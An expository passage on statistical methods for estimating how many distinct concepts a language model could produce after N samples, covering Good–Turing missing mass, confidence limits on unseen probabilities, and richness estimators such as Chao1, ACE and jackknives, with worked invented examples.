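# Estimating how many concepts a language model could still produce after N samples

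## A language model as a population to be sampled

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, with each piece chosen partly at random, so it often gives different answers to the same request. Someone who sends it a request N times and lists every distinct theorem, disease or product idea in the answers will usually end up with an incomplete list. A disease that appears in one of every ten thousand answers, for example, will probably not appear in the first thousand. Estimating how much is missing is an old statistical problem. Biologists face it when they count the species in an insect trap, and literary scholars face it when they count the distinct words in an author's surviving works. Their methods require only a record of how often each item on the list appeared.

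Statisticians call the unit they count a "species" or "class", even when it is a word. For language models, "concept" is a more convenient term, and it covers theorems, diseases, product ideas and topics.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, want such lists for evaluation. A model asked for theorems mostly names famous ones, and a rare one may not appear in hundreds of queries even if the model can produce it. Ranking models by the theorems observed can therefore give the wrong order. Asking a model how many theorems it can name doesn't help either, because the replies are often inconsistent or exaggerated.

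Auditing is another reason. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) had sixteen open models continue short openings that name no subject, such as "Actually,", and collected 256,000 texts. Llama models sometimes produced repetitive passages, some of which contained links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. A test on a fixed topic would probably not have found these links. A developer who finds one unexpected behavior like this will want to know how many other kinds the sample missed.

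Sampling a model has smaller uses too. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) measures a model's uncertainty by the spread of distinct meanings among its answers, but a handful of answers will miss some meanings. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), a study of AI welfare, researchers sent each model three open invitations to talk about anything, 100 times each, and ranked the themes of the replies.

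### What one draw is

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose that after the prompt "Name a theorem" a model gives "Fermat's" a probability of 0.02, then "little" 0.3, then "theorem" 0.9. An answer that opens with those three words has probability 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.0054, about one in 185. The population is all possible texts, each with its probability. There are far too many texts to list, but anyone with access to the model can sample from them.

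Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, describe two settings that reshape the probabilities before each pick. Temperature raises every probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Values below 1 favour the likely tokens, and values above 1 even things out. Top-p takes the tokens in order, most likely first, until their probabilities add up to at least p. It discards the others and rescales what is left. Here are both at work on an invented case, in which a model has four candidates for the last word of "My favourite food is":

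| Setting | pizza | pasta | sushi | haggis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0 |

At temperature 0.5 haggis is rare, but enough draws will produce it. At top-p 0.9 it is impossible at this step however many draws one takes, and it can appear only if the model reaches it through another wording. Top-p can therefore remove concepts from the population entirely. The purpose of the cut is to keep out nonsense. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from the full probabilities of GPT-2 Large, the text was incoherent, and they traced this to tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together come up too often. Removing unlikely tokens fixes this problem, but it also removes rare diseases.

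Users cannot always choose the temperature or top-p. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists both among the settings that have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7, so anyone who samples that model gets the distribution the provider serves.

A draw is independent when earlier answers have no influence on it. In practice, this requires a fresh session for each draw, with the same model, prompt and settings. Asking "and another?" in the same conversation does not give an independent draw, because the conversation already contains the earlier answers. Long lists have the same problem. Li and colleagues asked for twenty theorems in each of 30,000 queries, and a model that has just written "Pythagorean theorem" is unlikely to write it again two lines later. The course notes *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* point out that animal sightings may not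 be independent either, because some animals run in herds.

The prompt defines the population as much as the model does. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) uses the prompt "Think of a food..." as an illustration. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, should spread its probability over many foods, whereas a more committed model settles on one before it writes its first token. In fifty samples on similarly open prompts, a model further trained to follow instructions covered a narrower range of topics than the base model in every domain tried. The number of concepts a model can produce is therefore defined only for a particular prompt and particular settings.

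### From texts to frequency counts

Two answers can name the same theorem in different words, so a labelling rule is needed to assign each output, or each item in an output, to a concept. Li and colleagues look up every theorem name in Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and treat two names as one concept if they lead to the same page, so "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" count once. Kwon and Zou have another language model give each text a category and a subcategory. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares ideas from people and from models, includes a rule that links any two ideas whose computed similarity exceeds a threshold and counts each linked cluster as a concept. If each text carries one concept, the probability of a concept under any labelling rule is the sum of the probabilities of the texts assigned to it.

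Researchers also have to decide which outputs to discard. Kwon and Zou dropped 9,682 texts that their labelling model marked "unknown" or "failed". Li and colleagues counted 702 concepts from ChatGPT-4o-chat when they accepted only names containing the word "theorem", and 974 when they also accepted lemmas, laws, principles and the like.

Once every mention has a label, most estimators can ignore the concepts' names and order and use only the frequency counts. The number of concepts seen exactly once (singletons) is f1, the number seen exactly twice (doubletons) is f2, and so on. For example, five answers that name Pythagoras, Fermat, Pythagoras, Bayes and Pythagoras give f1 = 2 and f3 = 1.

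A larger example, also invented, will do for most purposes. Someone sends a model the same prompt 1,000 times, in 1,000 fresh sessions, and each answer names one concept. The 1,000 mentions turn out to contain 150 distinct concepts:

| Times seen | Number of concepts | Mentions they account for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f1 = 60 | 60 |
| 2 | f2 = 20 | 40 |
| 3 | f3 = 12 | 36 |
| 4 | f4 = 8 | 32 |
| 5 | f5 = 6 | 30 |
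| 6 | f6 = 5 | 30 |
| 7 | f7 = 4 | 28 |
| 8 | f8 = 3 | 24 |
| 9 or more | 32 | 720 |
| Total | 150 | 1,000 |

In the table, the 32 most common concepts account for 720 of the mentions, while the 60 singletons make up 40 percent of the list but only 6 percent of the mentions. The singletons provide most of the evidence about what is missing. Each appeared only once and could easily have been missed, so a large number of singletons suggests that the sample probably did miss many other concepts.

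### Three questions about the missing concepts

How complete is that list of 150? The question can mean three things, and *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) gives each its own symbol.

Asking how many concepts remain can mean asking how likely the next draw is to be new. This probability is called the missing mass, and it equals the total probability of all concepts not yet seen. One minus the missing mass is the sample coverage. If coverage is 94 percent, a future mention has a 94 percent chance of being of a concept already on the list, but the list may still hold only a small fraction of the concepts. It is also easy to set the missing mass to zero by accident, by treating observed shares as probabilities. Sampson, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation*, gives the example of a person who logs a thousand birds in a garden without seeing a nightingale, in which case the observed shares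 would give nightingales a probability of zero.

The question can also mean how many new concepts a given number of further draws would yield. The answer is a count, which is meaningful only if the number of draws is stated.

Or, finally: how many concepts are there in all, seen and unseen? Statisticians call that number richness.

Two models can match on one of the three answers and differ widely on the others. Suppose models A and B have each yielded 150 concepts and each has a missing mass of 6 percent, so the next draw is equally likely to be new for both. That 6 percent is split equally among 60 missing concepts in A and among 60,000 in B. Another 1,000 draws would yield about 38 new concepts from A and about 60 from B. Another 100,000 would yield practically all of the 60 from A and about 5,700 from B. Richness is 210 for A and 60,150 for B. A developer deciding whether to pay for 1,000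 more draws can almost ignore the difference between the two models, but it is crucial for anyone who wants to state the size of a model's repertoire.

Richness is not a useful quantity to estimate when it is infinite. The notes on *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* give the example of gaps between successive uses of a word in a text, which can have infinitely many lengths. The chance that the next gap has a length not seen before can still be estimated. In a simulation with samples of 500 gaps, the average estimate was 0.37 and the actual share of new lengths was 0.39.

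Without a cutoff such as top-p, a language model assigns every token a probability above zero, so the population includes almost any concept that words can express, even one with odds of one in a trillion trillion. Counting all of these concepts would give much the same total for a good model and a bad one. It is more sensible to estimate the size of the effective support, meaning the set of concepts whose probability exceeds a stated floor under a stated prompt and decoding setting.

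### Butterflies, moths and the Naval Enigma

Forecasts of further discoveries go back to *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943). Corbet had a collection of Malayan butterflies with 620 species, of which 118 were represented by one specimen and 74 by two. Williams had run a light trap for four years at Rothamsted, a research station in Hertfordshire, and had caught 15,609 moths of 240 species. The most common species accounted for 2,349 moths, while 35 species were caught only once. Fisher, the statistician of the three, found a curve that fitted both collections.

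Williams then used the curve to predict future catches. Doubling the catch would add about 30 species. To reach the 461 species on record for Hertfordshire, the trap would have to catch more than three million insects, which would take nearly a thousand years. Reaching all 681 British species would take almost half a million years. A collector could use and check the forecast for the next few years.

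The moth catches also show what happens when the population changes during sampling. Conditions varied from year to year, and Williams estimated that the same number of moths caught in a single year would have included only about 226 species. A second trap 400 yards away, on a roof overlooking gardens, caught a more varied mix of one moth family than the trap in the fields. Rewording a prompt halfway through a run similarly changes the population being sampled.

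The chance of meeting something new became a statistical problem in wartime codebreaking. Operators of the German Naval Enigma, a cipher machine, chose three-letter groups from a book and enciphered them with one of nine tables. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) recounts that the codebreakers at Bletchley Park needed to know which table was in force on a given day, and could exploit the operators' preference for some groups over others. To do so, they needed a probability for each of 17,576 possible groups, all of them unlikely, from rather little data. Alan Turing saw that the frequency counts held information that the tally for any single group did not.

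I. J. Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. He published the method with Turing's permission in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953), which discusses animals and literary vocabulary but does not mention ciphers. Good worked for the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Zabell notes that the journal left out his employer, which it normally printed. Even *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes the species problem without mentioning the Enigma, and the connection became public only in 2000. The 1953 paper gives a simple estimate, from the singletons alone, of the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. Good mostly declined to estimate the number of species still missing.

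Ecologists have tried to estimate that number, but they have not settled on a method. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, from April 2025, covers several methods that fit a curve to the data and read the total off it, and the choice of curve can greatly affect the result. *Estimating Animal Abundance in Ground Beef Batches Assayed with Molecular Markers*, which uses the same statistics to estimate how many animals went into a batch of minced beef, lists earlier estimates for Corbet's butterflies of 719, 815, 850 and 1,000 species, depending on the model. Corbet had 620, so these estimates imply that he missed between 99 and 380 species.

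## The chance that the next output is a new concept

The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is much easier to estimate than the number of species Corbet missed, for which estimates differ by hundreds. In a 1953 paper, Good estimated this chance by dividing the number of singletons by the sample size, f1/N. The invented sample of 1,000 answers has 60 singletons, so its estimated missing mass is 60/1,000, or 6 percent, and its estimated coverage is 94 percent. The formula, now known as the Good–Turing estimate, requires no assumption about how the probability is spread over the concepts.

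### Leaving out one draw at a time

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) briefly explains why we can use the concepts already on the list to estimate the chance of a new one. If we set aside one of the 1,000 answers and treat the other 999 as the sample, the answer we set aside is new only if its concept appears nowhere else, which makes it a singleton. If we do this for every answer in turn, 60 of the 1,000 are new.

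The five answers named Pythagoras, Fermat, Pythagoras, Bayes and Pythagoras. Only two of them, Fermat and Bayes, named someone who didn't appear in the other four. The estimated chance that the next answer names someone new is therefore 2/5, or 40 percent.

The argument uses an answer set aside from the sample as a stand-in for the next answer, which is valid only if the answers are drawn independently from the same population. If each answer is a list, one should set aside a whole answer at a time. The number of concepts that appear in only one answer, divided by the number of answers, then estimates how many new concepts the next answer will add. A labelling rule that mistakes a paraphrase for a new concept creates a false singleton, which raises f1 and therefore the estimate.

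The estimate also applies only to the procedure that produced the sample. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collect short pieces of prompt that improve a model's performance. They take these pieces from online searches, a language model's suggestions and the output of another prompt-improving program. They point out that their estimates cover only what these three sources have not yet produced, not pieces that some other source might find. Each source also delivers its pieces in one batch, so the draws are not fully independent.

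### How far off the estimate can be

Each of the leave-one-out checks uses 999 answers, not 1,000. On average, f1/N therefore equals the missing mass after N − 1 draws, which is slightly higher than the missing mass after N. The size of the difference is easy to bound. The chance that N − 1 draws all miss a concept of probability p, and that the next draw hits it, is p(1−p)^(N−1). The sum of this over all concepts is the expected missing mass after N − 1 draws, an identity that *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, also uses. With N in place of N − 1, the sum gives the expected missing mass after N draws. Subtracting one from the other leaves

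Σ p(1−p)^(N−1) − Σ p(1−p)^N = Σ p · [p(1−p)^(N−1)].

The term in square brackets, multiplied by N, is the probability that a concept appears exactly once in N draws. A probability is at most 1, so the bracketed term is at most 1/N. The right-hand side is an average of these terms, with weights p that sum to one, so it is also at most 1/N. For 1,000 answers, the bias is at most a tenth of a percentage point.

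Chance variation matters far more. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz published in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true missing mass by no more than

1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/N).

The first term allows for the bias. The second allows for random variation in both the number of singletons and which concepts the sample misses. For N = 10,000 and γ = 0.05, ln(4/γ) is 4.38, the square root is 0.021, and the bound is 0.051, or about 5 percentage points either way. For N = 1,000 it is 16 points, so in the invented example we can say only that the missing mass is between 0 and 22 percent.

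(Kalai and colleagues need the guarantee for training data, not for outputs. They argue that if 20 percent of the birthdays in a model's training data appear there only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong before any further training.)

The usual error is much smaller than the guarantee allows, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible population and its proof adds up several pessimistic steps. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, shows that the average squared error is at most about 0.608/N. Taking the square root gives a typical error of at most about 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 draws and 2.5 points for 1,000. The worst case is a population of about 1.17N equally likely concepts.

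Skorski also gives a formula for the average squared error that needs only f1, f2 and N:

[2f2/N + (f1/N)(1 − f1/N)] / N.

In the invented example this is (0.04 + 0.0564)/1,000, and its square root, the typical error, is about 1 percentage point. Allowing twice that on each side gives a missing mass of 4 to 8 percent. This range is much more useful than 0 to 22 percent, but it isn't guaranteed to contain the true value.

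Very small samples can give misleading estimates. After a single draw, the estimate is always 100 percent. If twenty answers name four concepts five times each, the estimate is zero, though a fifth concept may still exist. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) studies a program that sorts data into clusters and gives different results from different random starts. It warns that a rule based only on f1/N may stop the restarts too early for this reason.

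### Ruling out common concepts

Many concepts can be missing even when the missing mass is low. Models A and B in the earlier comparison both had 94 percent coverage, but the list held 71 percent of A's concepts and only 0.25 percent of B's. The missing mass also doesn't show whether any single missing concept is fairly common. An auditor may care more about that than about the total, because one harmful behavior that appears in one of every 200 answers is probably worse than a thousand oddities that almost nobody will see.

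If a single concept has probability p, the chance that N independent draws all miss it is (1−p)^N. For example, a disease that appears in one of every ten thousand answers has a 90 percent chance of being absent from the first thousand. Setting (1−p)^N equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a given disease appears in none of 1,000 answers, we can be 95 percent confident that its probability is below 0.3 percent.

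Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, uses the example of a New Zealand report that listed 58 new cancer cases in one year among Maori women and girls under 30. The cases covered 37 of the 75 cancer types in the study. By the rule of three, any one of the other 38 types could still account for about 5 percent of cases in this group.

The 3/N rule works for one concept chosen before looking at the sample. It does not show that every concept with a probability above 3/N has appeared in the sample. If 100 concepts each have a probability of 0.3 percent, a thousand draws will miss about five of them. One remedy is to replace the 3 with ln(k/0.05), where k is the number of possible concepts, but nobody knows k for a language model.

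Painsky derives a limit that covers all unseen concepts at once and does not depend on k. At 95 percent confidence it is 0.78 percent for 1,000 draws and 0.10 percent for 10,000. A short counting argument, which Kalai and colleagues use as a step in a proof, leads to practically the same figures:

1. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 1/p concepts can have a probability of p or more.
2. N draws miss any given one of these with a chance of at most (1−p)^N.
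3. The chance that they miss at least one is therefore at most (1−p)^N / p.

Setting the last expression to 5 percent tells us how many draws to make:

| To rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a probability above | For one concept named in advance | For all unseen concepts at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 300 draws | 760 draws |
| 0.5 percent | 600 | 1,660 |
| 0.1 percent | 3,000 | 9,900 |
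| 0.01 percent | 30,000 | 122,000 |

These numbers do not depend on what the sample turns out to contain, so a developer can fix the number of draws before starting.

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how common an unseen concept can be when each answer may contain several concepts. The method uses only whether each concept is present or absent in each answer. The paper proves that no limit based on N alone can work if the number of concepts is unlimited, because one answer could contain any number of fairly common concepts, and with enough of those, some will be missing from the sample by chance. Its limit therefore also uses the average number of concepts per answer. If every answer lists twenty theorems, 1,000 answers rule out an unseen theorem that appears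 in more than about 1.05 percent of answers. The counting argument gives the same figure (with 20/p in place of 1/p in the first step), and it does not require the theorems within one list to be independent.

Colombi and colleagues apply their limit to tumor samples. New mutations keep appearing at an almost constant rate as the number of patients grows, so the lists are far from complete. The limits still show that each unseen mutation occurs in fewer than 5 percent of patients, and for breast cancer the limit is close to 1 percent.

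They also use the limit as a stopping rule, sampling until it falls below a chosen threshold. In simulations with 1,500 species and a threshold of 0.5 percent, they compared this rule with one that ecologists use, which stops when estimated coverage passes 99 percent. When few species were very rare, the coverage rule usually stopped before finding every species above the threshold, and in one such population it missed about a tenth of them. With a long tail of rare species, it found the common ones but kept sampling far longer than necessary.

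False singletons make the coverage rule worse. If 1 percent of the records are errors that each look like a new species, estimated coverage never passes 99 percent and the sampling never ends. Labelling mistakes produce false singletons in language-model samples too. The rules of Colombi and colleagues missed almost no species above the threshold, with or without errors.

The limits from Colombi and colleagues depend on the data, so a stopping point chosen by watching the limit fall does too. A limit that is valid at every fixed sample size is not necessarily valid at a size chosen this way. Colombi and colleagues state that the guarantee still holds, and in their simulations it did, with error rates at or below 5 percent. The draw counts in the table avoid the issue because they are fixed in advance.

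### Better estimates from the same data

The Good–Turing estimate uses only the singletons. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that it is the first term of a longer sum,

f1/N − f2/C(N,2) + f3/C(N,3) − …,

where C(N,k) is the number of ways to pick k draws out of N. On average the full sum equals the missing mass after N draws, apart from a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. In the invented example the second term is 20/499,500, so it lowers the estimate from 6 percent to 5.996 percent. The longer sum removes nearly all of the bias, but there was hardly any bias to remove. In their tests its squared error was about the same as Good–Turing's, since almost all of that error comes from chance variation.

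Lee and Böhme therefore looked for formulas whose estimates vary less. One can write the expected missing mass in a huge number of equivalent ways, and each leads to a different estimator. They search for the formula with the smallest estimated error on the given sample using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters its best candidates and keeps the improvements. The search takes about seven minutes.

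In tests on six kinds of population with 200 concepts each, the new formulas' squared error averaged 74, 77 and 84 percent of Good–Turing's for samples of 100, 200 and 400 draws. Cutting the squared error by a fifth cuts the typical error by only about a tenth, for example from 1 percentage point to 0.9 on an estimate of 6 percent. On the most uneven population, with 100 draws, the new formulas did slightly worse than Good–Turing on average. This is a concern for language models because they tend to name a few famous theorems over and over.

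Good–Turing can also correct the probabilities of concepts already on the list. A concept seen r times gets the estimate (r+1) · f(r+1) / (f(r) · N). In the invented example, a singleton gets 2 × 20/(60 × 1,000), or about 0.07 percent, which is lower than its observed share of 0.1 percent. The formula is unreliable for common concepts. For example, a concept seen 50 times gets an estimate of zero if no concept was seen 51 times. Practitioners avoid this by smoothing the frequency counts or by using observed shares above some cutoff, and the estimates depend on the smoothing or cutoff they choose.

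Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, avoid these choices with a method called nonparametric maximum likelihood. It finds the spread of probabilities that makes the observed counts most likely, then uses it to estimate each concept's probability. They compare it with an ideal method that knows all the probabilities but not which concept has which. In the worst case, their method's extra error relative to this ideal shrinks roughly as N^(−2/3), while that of a standard patched version of Good–Turing shrinks no faster than roughly N^(−1/2). Their method also did consistently better on simulated data, English texts and surnames from the US census.

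It is hard to say how much the method would help someone with 10,000 outputs. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, including a logarithm raised to the fourteenth power. The error they describe covers the whole list of probabilities, so a method can reduce it without estimating the missing mass any better. The method as Han and colleagues define it also requires the number of possible items, which is unknown for a language model.

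Someone who runs an open model can compute the probability of each text as well as count how often it appears. Subtracting the total probability of all the distinct texts seen from one gives the exact chance that the next text is new. This is only an upper limit on the chance of a new concept, since a new text often expresses an old concept. *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (2026) covers the case in which only the relative probabilities of the sampled items are known. It replaces the observed f1 with the expected number of singletons, given which items appeared and their relative probabilities. This removes some of the random variation in f1.

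### Deciding whether to ask again

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses missing mass to decide how many times to put the same question to a language model. It builds on conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95 percent. The method is calibrated on questions whose answers are known. A language model's samples may not include the right answer, so the paper allows the set to include a catch-all, "everything else". A set that includes the catch-all is always correct but nearly useless, so the aim is to include it as rarely as possible with a limited number of queries.

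The estimated missing mass helps to decide when to include the catch-all, but the decision to query again depends on how much one more query would reduce that mass. The expected reduction equals the chance that the next two answers match each other and differ from everything seen so far. Noorani and colleagues estimate it as 2f2/N². In the invented example that is 40/1,000,000, so the next query should lower the missing mass by about 0.004 percentage points.

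The estimated missing mass can be high even when the estimated reduction in it is low. Suppose a model gives a different answer every time it gets a certain question. The estimated missing mass stays at 100 percent, but the estimated reduction is zero because there are no doubletons, so the budget is better spent on another question. Noorani and colleagues keep querying the model with each question until the estimated reduction falls below a threshold, which they set so that the average number of queries fits the budget.

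They compared their method with two earlier ones, Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen, on questions about geometric shapes, school mathematics and dates. All three methods used the same average number of queries. The table gives the share of sets that included the catch-all:

| Questions | Promised frequency | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | Noorani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
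| Geometric shapes | 60 percent | 40 percent | 38 percent | 7 percent |
| School mathematics | 95 percent | 70 percent | 61 percent | 16 percent |
| Dates | 70 percent | 32 percent | 51 percent | 25 percent |

The gains are large, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because the two earlier methods had no catch-all until Noorani and colleagues added one. The models tested, Llama-3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, are also small and old by current standards.

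Some of their other tests allowed an average of only 7 to 30 queries per question, which makes f1 and f2 very rough guides. Bad estimates only lead to larger sets or more use of the catch-all. The promised frequency still holds because the tuning on known answers makes up for them. The tuning is also needed because a model that repeats one wrong answer thirty times has an estimated missing mass of zero.

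## The total number of concepts and its lower bounds

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. For a language model sampled without a cutoff, the support is too large to be informative, and a top-p cutoff doesn't help much. If top-p leaves three tokens to choose from at each of 40 steps, there are still 3^40 possible texts, or about 12 billion billion.

The effective support is a more useful target, but it requires a stated probability floor. With a floor of 1 in 10,000, it is the number of diseases that have at least that probability for a given prompt, temperature and top-p. This number is at most 10,000, because probabilities add up to one. The right floor depends on the purpose. A company whose model answers a million requests a day has reason to care about a concept that appears once in a million answers, but a researcher with 5,000 answers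 has almost no information about such concepts.

We can't tell from a sample whether a rare concept's probability is above or below the floor. A concept that appears once in 1,000 answers may have a probability of 1 in 500 or 1 in a million. The most common estimators therefore ignore the floor and try to put a lower bound on the total number of concepts, however rare.

### Chao1

The best-known lower bound is Chao1, which Anne Chao published in 1984. It adds f1²/(2·f2) to the number of concepts seen, where f1 is the number of concepts seen exactly once (singletons) and f2 the number seen exactly twice (doubletons). The invented sample of 1,000 answers has 60 singletons and 20 doubletons, which gives 3,600/40 = 90 missing concepts. Adding these to the 150 seen gives a total of 240.

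The figure of 90 missing concepts comes from two Good–Turing estimates. The missing mass is 6 percent, and singletons, the concepts that appeared once, have an average probability of about 0.067 percent. If the missing concepts were as common as the singletons, there would be 6/0.067, or about 90, of them. But concepts that never appeared are on average rarer than singletons, so there are probably more than 90.

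Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator*, give a short formal derivation. Let λ = Np be the number of times we expect a concept of probability p to appear in N draws. For a rare concept, the chance of no appearance is about e^(−λ), the chance of exactly one is λe^(−λ), and the chance of exactly two is λ²e^(−λ)/2. Summing over all concepts gives the expected frequency counts, with f0 for the number of missing concepts:

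E[f0] = Σ e^(−λ),  E[f1] = Σ λe^(−λ),  E[f2] = Σ λ²e^(−λ)/2.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ ab)² ≤ Σ a² · Σ b² for any two lists of numbers a and b. If we set a = √(e^(−λ)) and b = λ√(e^(−λ)), the left side is E[f1]² and the right side is E[f0] · 2E[f2]. Therefore

E[f0] ≥ E[f1]² / (2E[f2]).

Chao1 replaces the expected counts with the observed ones. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) gives the version for a fixed number of draws, which has an extra factor of (N−1)/N. In the example, this factor lowers the 90 to 89.9.

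The two sides of the inequality are equal when every concept has the same λ. Common concepts add little to either side, because e^(−λ) is close to zero for them. Chao1 is therefore about right when the rare concepts are about equally likely, and too low when some are much rarer than others.

*An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species* includes a general formula that allows a rough check of this, because it can use concepts seen three times instead of doubletons. The estimate of unseen concepts is then √(f1³/(6·f3)), which is about 55 in the invented example. If all the concepts behind these counts were equally likely, 55 and 90 would differ only by chance. A gap this wide suggests that the concepts are not equally likely, so 90 is more likely a minimum than the actual number.

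Corbet's butterfly sample had 118 singletons and 74 doubletons, so Chao1 adds 94 species to the 620 he caught. The total of 714 is just below the lowest of the earlier estimates, 719.

The inequality holds for expected counts, so the estimate from a particular sample can still exceed the true number. Chance could easily have produced 16 or 25 doubletons instead of 20, and the estimate of 90 would then have been 112 or 72. Labelling mistakes distort the estimate more because the formula squares the number of singletons. Twenty false singletons would raise the estimate from 90 to 160. Chiu and Chao work with DNA data, in which sequencing errors can inflate the singletons to more than 60 percent of the list, so they discard the observed f1 and estimate it from f2, f3 and f4.

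When there are no doubletons, the formula divides by zero. The usual substitute is f1(f1−1)/2. If twenty answers name twenty different concepts, the estimate is 190 missing concepts, and for a hundred answers with a hundred different concepts, it is 4,950. Without any repeats, the estimate depends only on the sample size and mainly shows that the sample is too small. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid switching formulas by always adding one to f2, which changes the 90 to 86.

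### Why the estimates differ

A simpler estimator divides the number of concepts seen by the sample coverage. For the invented sample, this gives 150/0.94, or about 160 concepts, which implies that only about ten are missing.

Using the coverage ratio means counting 94 percent of the mentions as 94 percent of the concepts, which is correct only if all concepts are equally likely. The average concept on the list has a probability of 0.94/150, or 0.63 percent. A concept that common should appear about six times in 1,000 answers and has about a 0.2 percent chance of not appearing at all, so a sample is very unlikely to miss ten such concepts. The missing concepts must therefore be much rarer than the average listed one, and there must be more than ten of them.

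Jackknife estimators are based on how much the list shrinks when we remove one draw at a time. The list gets shorter only if the draw was a singleton, so on average it loses f1/N concepts. If the number of missing concepts falls in proportion to 1/N, this loss implies that about f1 are still missing. The estimated total is then 150 + 60 = 210. A second-order version adds 2·f1 − f2 instead and gives 250. The length of the list limits both corrections, however many concepts are missing. The first-order jackknife can at most double the list, so it could never come near the 60,150 concepts of model B in the earlier comparison.

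The abundance-based coverage estimator (ACE) applies the coverage ratio only to rare concepts, because the common ones are certain to be on the list. The usual definition of rare is at most ten appearances. The invented table groups everything above eight, so here the cutoff is eight:

1. There are 118 rare concepts with 280 mentions, of which 60 are singletons. Coverage among the rare concepts is 1 − 60/280, or 79 percent.
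2. Dividing 118 by this coverage gives 150. Adding the 32 common concepts gives 182.
3. The rare concepts are not equally likely either, so ACE adds a correction based on how unevenly their mentions are spread. Here it is 43, for a total of 225.

Each estimate implies an average probability for the missing concepts, which we get by dividing the missing mass of 6 percent by their number:

| Estimator | Missing concepts | Total | Average probability of a missing concept |
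|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio | 10 | 160 | 0.63 percent |
| First-order jackknife | 60 | 210 | 0.10 percent |
| ACE | 75 | 225 | 0.08 percent |
| Chao1 | 90 | 240 | 0.067 percent |
| Second-order jackknife | 100 | 250 | 0.06 percent |

The estimators agree about the missing mass and disagree only about how thinly it is spread.

*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* compares many methods on simulated populations of 10,000 species. Chao1 and ACE were among the most accurate of the methods that don't require the population's size, but they greatly underestimated the total when the sample was small or a few species dominated. Language models also name a few famous concepts repeatedly, so we should expect Chao1 and ACE to underestimate the number of concepts too. More complex methods overestimated in some cases and underestimated in others. Chao1 and ACE overestimated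 in one population once the sample contained more than 40 percent of all individuals, but a sample can't reach such a share of a language model's outputs, because their number isn't fixed.

*Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) shows on real data how much the estimate can depend on the choice of estimator. In one example, 55 households in an Indian village had recorded cases of cholera, and the aim was to estimate the total number infected, including those with no recorded cases. The counts were consistent with equal rates in all households, and four estimators gave totals between 82 and 88. The other example has 2,586 gene fragments from 1,825 genes, 1,434 of which appeared only once. The coverage ratio gives about 4,100 genes, Chao1 about 5,900, a relative of ACE about 10,000, and another published estimator a negative number.

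Mao and Lindsay also prove that Chao1 is the first in a series of lower bounds, each using more of the frequency counts and coming closer to the true number. The next bound uses f1 to f4, and for the invented sample it gives 164 missing concepts where Chao1 gives 90. It is also much less stable, since changing f4 from 8 to 6 would raise the 164 to 411.

### Answers that name several concepts

Chao1 treats each mention as a separate draw. When each answer is a list, the mentions within it are not independent, so it is better to record only whether each concept appears in each answer. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) describes the standard model for such data, in which each concept has its own probability of appearing in an answer, and these probabilities don't have to add up to one.

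Chao2 is the version of Chao1 for these records. It adds Q1²/(2·Q2) to the number of concepts observed, where Q1 is the number of concepts that appear in exactly one answer and Q2 the number that appear in exactly two. Suppose 100 answers list ten diseases each, and 40 diseases appear in only one answer and 16 in exactly two. Chao2 then estimates that at least 40²/(2·16) = 50 diseases are missing.

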